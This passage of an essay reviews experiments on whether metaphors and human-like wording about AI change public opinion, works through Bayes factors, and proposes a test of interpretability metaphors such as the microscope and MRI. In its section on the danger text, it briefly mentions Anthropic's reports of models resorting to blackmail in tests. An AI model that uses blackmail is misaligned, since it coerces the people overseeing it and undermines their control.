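Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). Much of the disagreement was about how to classify one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch programmes. Both teams had counted these as enforcement, but when Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked a new sample of 242 people to match measures to metaphors, most of those who picked neighbourhood watches matched them with the virus. After reclassifying this measure and counting only first choices, they found that people in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment who read the beast metaphor were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose enforcement than those who read the virus metaphor.

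This reanalysis is weak evidence on its own. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined those data with data from a new experiment and kept the old classification, the effect reversed. They got a clearer result from a further experiment with only two options, street patrols and education. Of 521 people, 54.4% chose the option that matched their metaphor, where 50% would mean no effect. That is a difference of about 9 percentage points between readers of the beast and virus metaphors, roughly half the difference in the original experiments.

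A metaphor can therefore change opinions, but probably by less than the first results suggested. These experiments changed one or a few words. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) distinguishes metaphors in individual words from metaphors at the level of concepts. "Microscope" can be a single word in a headline, but Anthropic has also built whole announcements around a comparison with biology. Experiments that change so few words may understate the effect of an extended comparison like this.

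### Plain and human-like descriptions of AI

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether human-like wording affects how Americans with no background in computer science see AI. Each person answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages and then answered more questions. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 people.

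Some participants read about language models, and others read about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. For each technology, one group read a version that described it in human terms and another read a plain version. A fifth group, of 97 people, read about the dangers of AI.

To make a text plainer, the researchers replaced verbs associated with people, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it. They also rewrote sentences so that people used the system as a tool, whereas in the human-like version the system acted by itself.

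One of the passages about language models came from an article by Will Douglas Heaven in MIT Technology Review. Some participants read that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read a plain version in which nobody fully understood "the mechanisms behind them". The experiment could show whether human-like verbs change people's views of AI, but it did not vary how much of a model researchers appeared to understand, since both versions described experts' understanding as incomplete.

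The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. For each question, Hou and colleagues compared how much the answers changed after the human-like text with how much they changed after the plain text.

### What the Bayes factors show

An ordinary significance test cannot distinguish evidence that wording has no effect from a lack of evidence either way. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

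Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the data if there is no effect ÷ probability of the data if there is an effect

Suppose a coin lands heads 5 times in 10 tosses. A fair coin does this about 25% of the time, and a coin that lands heads 80% of the time does it about 2.6% of the time, so the Bayes factor in favour of the fair coin is about 9. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives 5 heads in about 20% of cases, so against that alternative the factor is only about 1.2. This result is good evidence against a heavily biased coin but almost no evidence against a slightly biased one.

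By the usual convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence for no effect, and one above 10 is strong evidence. Below 1/3, the data favour an effect. Anything in between is inconclusive. The first three columns of results below compare human-like with plain wording, and the last compares answers before and after the text about dangers:

| Outcome | Language models | Recommendation systems | Both technologies | Danger text |
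|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility for harm | 2.6 | 1.6 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Developer's responsibility for harm | 4.9 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| AI system's responsibility for harm | 2.8 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Loss of human control | 1.9 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| AI will be as good as doctors | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| Preference for AI over doctors | 6.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| AI will be as good as teachers | 0.6 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
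| Preference for AI over teachers | 3.7 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| AI will replace experts | 4.4 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| AI can replace human interaction | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| All six questions about work | 3.3 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 3.1 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 0.03 |
| Overall effect on society | 6.6 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 0.000007 |

The combined results for the two technologies gave moderate evidence that wording had no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes. For safety testing, the results were 8 times as likely if wording had no effect as if it had one. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 89% confident that wording had no effect.

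The exception was the question of whether AI will be as good as teachers within 10 to 20 years. Agreement rose from 30% to 34% among people who read the human-like text about language models, but hardly changed among those who read the plain text. This difference could easily be luck. Its p-value was 0.052, and with 13 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one reaching that level would be about 50% even if wording had no effect.

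The results depend on how large an effect the researchers expected. They assumed that if wording mattered, it would typically shift answers by about an eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. When they repeated the analysis for each technology assuming effects half as large, the number of outcomes with at least moderate evidence for no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. No outcome reached the threshold for an effect either. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large immediate effect of human-like wording, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

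To test whether reading human-like language leads people to use more of it themselves, Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading. For the texts about language models, a Bayes factor of 18 favoured no difference between the two wordings. People who had read about dangers used more human-like language afterwards, but the Bayes factor of 2.7 is inconclusive by the paper's own thresholds, although Hou and colleagues call it "strong evidence" of a change.

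### The text that changed views

The danger text included a report on catastrophic risks, a news article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of models that resorted to blackmail in tests. After reading it, people rated AI's effect on society 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale. Their confidence in safety testing was also about 0.3 points lower.

The result for safety testing needs care because the researchers asked different questions before and after the text. For example, they first asked whether testing could eliminate flaws and later whether it could prevent unexpected outcomes, and this change alone could have shifted the scores. Hou and colleagues compared the danger group only with itself, but the other four groups answered the same questions, and their scores rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points. Relative to those groups, confidence in the danger group fell by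 about half a point, so the text was probably responsible.

The danger text was included partly to check that the survey could detect a change of opinion after one reading session. The survey did detect changes in opinions about safety testing and AI's effect on society. For the other outcomes, the evidence was inconclusive or favoured no change. Since even an alarming text did not clearly change people's views on who is responsible for harm, it is less surprising that changing the verbs did not.

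These results resemble those of Steen and colleagues' crime experiments, where reading the report changed people's opinions but the metaphor had no effect. They suggest that a reader's view of interpretability will depend more on what an announcement claims than on whether it uses human-like verbs.

But a metaphor can also change a passage's meaning. If a newspaper replaces "a method that explained about a quarter of the prompts researchers tried" with "an MRI for AI", it omits the success rate and suggests a reliable medical test. Hou and colleagues tried to keep each passage's meaning the same when they changed its wording, so their experiment cannot show that changes like this are harmless.

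### Choosing between products

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked whether human-like wording makes people trust AI products more. They showed 954 people short descriptions of eight pairs of invented products, such as two surveillance drones or two tools for diagnosing illness. In each pair, one description used human-like wording and the other used plainer wording, and software randomly chose which product got which description.

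In the first study, people chose which product they would be more likely to trust for their own use and which they thought would give its users better results. In the second, each person answered only one of these questions.

The researchers tested four kinds of human-like wording. Some descriptions attributed thought to a product, as in "understands your dining preferences". Others presented it as acting independently or as talking to people. The fourth kind used biological metaphors. One description of "Judy", a tool for court juries, referred to "Judy's brain", with "digital neurons" that digest legal data, while the plainer version described a computer processor and algorithms. In the second study, the researchers gave each pair of products a different kind of wording.

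The table shows how many people trusted the product with the human-like description more for their own use:

| Pair of products | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant and investment recommendations | 57% (thinking) | 54% (acting) |
| Budget and email assistants | 56% (thinking) | 56% (acting) |
| Self-driving truck and bus | 52% (acting) | 49% (biology) |
| Surveillance drones | 43% (acting) | 50% (biology) |
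| Legal tools | 47% (biology) | 50% (talking) |
| Health diagnosis | 48% (biology) | 52% (talking) |
| Tutors | 52% (talking) | 47% (thinking) |
| Shopping assistants | 51% (talking) | 53% (thinking) |

Overall, people chose the human-like description 51.0% of the time. With almost 5,000 choices, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a large general preference is very unlikely. When asked which product would give better results, people chose the one with the human-like description 50.9% of the time.

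Biological metaphors did not increase trust. People chose the product with the biological wording 48.4% of the time for their own use and 49.2% for better results, neither significantly different from 50%. This is the closest result to the biology metaphor in interpretability, but it concerns products described as having "neurons" and "synapses". It doesn't show what readers conclude when researchers say they study a model as biologists study an organism.

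Some products may be more sensitive to wording than others. In both studies, people preferred human-like wording for the recommendation and assistant products, although the recommendation result was significant only in the first. People in the first study preferred the plainer description for drones, but the second study did not repeat this result. Perhaps people liked the idea of an app that understands their taste in restaurants and disliked the idea of a drone that patrols by itself.

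Inie and colleagues also report that people preferred the plain description of Judy but the human-like description of its rival, JurisDecide. This pattern probably reflects how many people saw each pair of descriptions, not their wording. Plain Judy always appeared beside human-like JurisDecide, and people had to choose between them, so both could get more votes than their alternative versions only if more people saw that pair. In the first study, the published counts show that 177 people saw it and 138 saw the reverse.

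Plain wording also caused misunderstandings. The plain description of the email assistant mentioned "automatic pattern matching" instead of artificial intelligence, and one participant trusted it with personal data "more than any AI". Another preferred a legal tool because they thought it did not use neural networks, but the description had only called them "weighted networks". People who write about interpretability could have the same difficulty, since a reader who doesn't know what an attribution graph is may understand less from the correct term than from a metaphor whose limits are clearly explained.

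In a 2025 study, John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy described AI in cars as "trustworthy" or "reliable" and also found no overall effect of wording on people's judgments, according to Hou and colleagues. But Pranav Khadpe and colleagues, whom Inie and colleagues cite, concluded in 2020 that metaphors affect how people perceive working with an AI system. The effect may depend on which metaphor researchers test and what they ask participants.

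### Repeated exposure

People who follow the news may read about AI that "thinks" every week for years. A survey immediately after one article measures how much that article changes someone's opinion, but not how long the change lasts. Suppose each article shifts a reader's opinion by an amount *d*, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift remains by the time the reader sees the next one. The total effect approaches

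*d* + *dr* + *dr*² + … = *d* ÷ (1 − *r*)

If each article shifts opinion by 1 point (*d*), the total shift approaches 2 points when half of the accumulated shift remains by the next article (*r* = 0.5), and 20 points when 95% remains. An experiment with a single reading session can estimate *d* but not *r*, so it would give the same result in both cases.

A metaphor's effect could also grow if it changes what people read next. In the experiment where people chose what to investigate, those who had read about crime as a beast were more likely to ask about police and prisons. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that people might in this way gather more and more evidence that fits the metaphor. Someone who thinks of interpretability as a medical scan might look up which models have passed it but not how many flaws it misses.

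Earlier exposure may also hide an effect. In the study by Hou and colleagues, 89% of participants had used a chatbot, and most had probably met human-like descriptions of AI many times. A single text, whether it describes AI in human-like or plain terms, may do little to change what they already believe. Hou and colleagues do not rule out an effect from gradual exposure, and they note that even small effects could matter when discussion of AI reaches very many people.

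Experimenters may also choose milder metaphors than the ones that worry critics. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017) reviewed 109 studies and compared experiments with analyses of political language. The metaphors in the language analyses were typically more negative and extreme than those in the experiments, and they more often came from real life.

### Legislators and officials

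The participants in these experiments were students, members of a Dutch consumer panel and people who take online surveys for money. They had no responsibility for AI policy, so their answers are a poor guide to how a legislator would respond to the same words.

Legislators may be less susceptible to a metaphor than survey participants, because they can question witnesses and hear from people who disagree. When Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the black box problem had been resolved, other people told lawmakers the opposite. Legislators also have time to ask what a "scan" can detect, whereas survey participants usually have to answer immediately.

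But busy officials may see only a short summary that keeps the metaphor and omits the limits. They may also hear the same comparison from a company, a newspaper and a colleague, and mistake this for independent confirmation. A small change in one person's judgment can matter more if that person is drafting a law. For example, an official who thinks a clean scan shows a model is safe might accept one in place of other tests.

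Experiments with officials would have to be smaller, because officials are far fewer and have less time. These experiments could still be useful if researchers asked about decisions officials face, such as whether to require a particular inspection before a model's release.

### A direct test of the interpretability metaphors

None of these experiments tested the microscope, the MRI or thought-reading. To do so, researchers could describe one interpretability result to several groups and change only the comparison. For example, everyone could read the same account of how a model used Texas to get from Dallas to Austin, with one of these opening sentences:

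| Version | Opening sentence |
|---|---|
| Plain | Researchers have a method for tracing some of the calculations inside an AI model. |
| Microscope | Researchers have built a microscope for looking inside an AI model. |
| MRI | Researchers have developed an MRI scan for AI models. |
| Thoughts | Researchers have found a way to read an AI model's thoughts. |

Half of each group would also read that the researchers found the method's explanations satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This would show whether a clear statement of the limits removes any effect of the metaphor. If it does, writers could keep the metaphor and state the limits beside it.

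The questions should be about what readers believe about interpretability, because the metaphor may be too remote from their general opinions about AI to change them. The first could be, "Out of 100 prompts the researchers tried, for how many could they explain how the model reached its answer?" The best available answer is about 25. If people who read about a microscope guessed 60 on average and people who read the plain version guessed 40, both groups would be overestimating, and the metaphor would have added 20 points to the error.

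A second question could be how many of 100 models with a hidden flaw the method would catch. Nobody has measured this for flaws that arise naturally, so the answer options should include "nobody knows yet", and the researchers could compare how many people in each group choose it. A third question could be whether a company should release a model once it passes the inspection or test its behaviour as well first. Readers of the MRI version might trust a clean result more than readers of the microscope version, even if both groups gave the same answer to the first question.

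Before the main experiment, the researchers should ask a separate group of people what real microscopes and MRI scans can do, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky did with beasts and viruses. If most people think that an MRI finds nearly every disease, the researchers can predict how the metaphor will mislead readers. They could also ask people for their own metaphors for AI, as Myra Cheng and colleagues did for a 2025 study of public opinion. People who already think of AI as a tool may respond differently to the word "thoughts" than people who think of it as a person.

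The earlier experiments suggest several precautions. An additional group should read that the method worked for 90 of 100 prompts. If this did not change people's estimates, the survey would be too insensitive to detect an effect of the metaphors. The researchers should decide how to classify every answer before seeing the data, to avoid another dispute like the one over neighbourhood watches. They should also use several interpretability results, because an effect might appear with one text and not another.

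The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 390 people for each opening sentence, or roughly 1,600 for all four. With 100 officials per sentence, the researchers could expect to detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

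A month later, the researchers could ask the same people the same questions without showing them the text again. This would estimate how much of the effect lasts, which single-session experiments don't measure. To test repeated exposure, they could send people a weekly newsletter about AI for several months, giving each group the same news in different words. This study would cost more and some participants would drop out, but its readers would encounter the metaphors much as the public does, a few sentences at a time and among other news.
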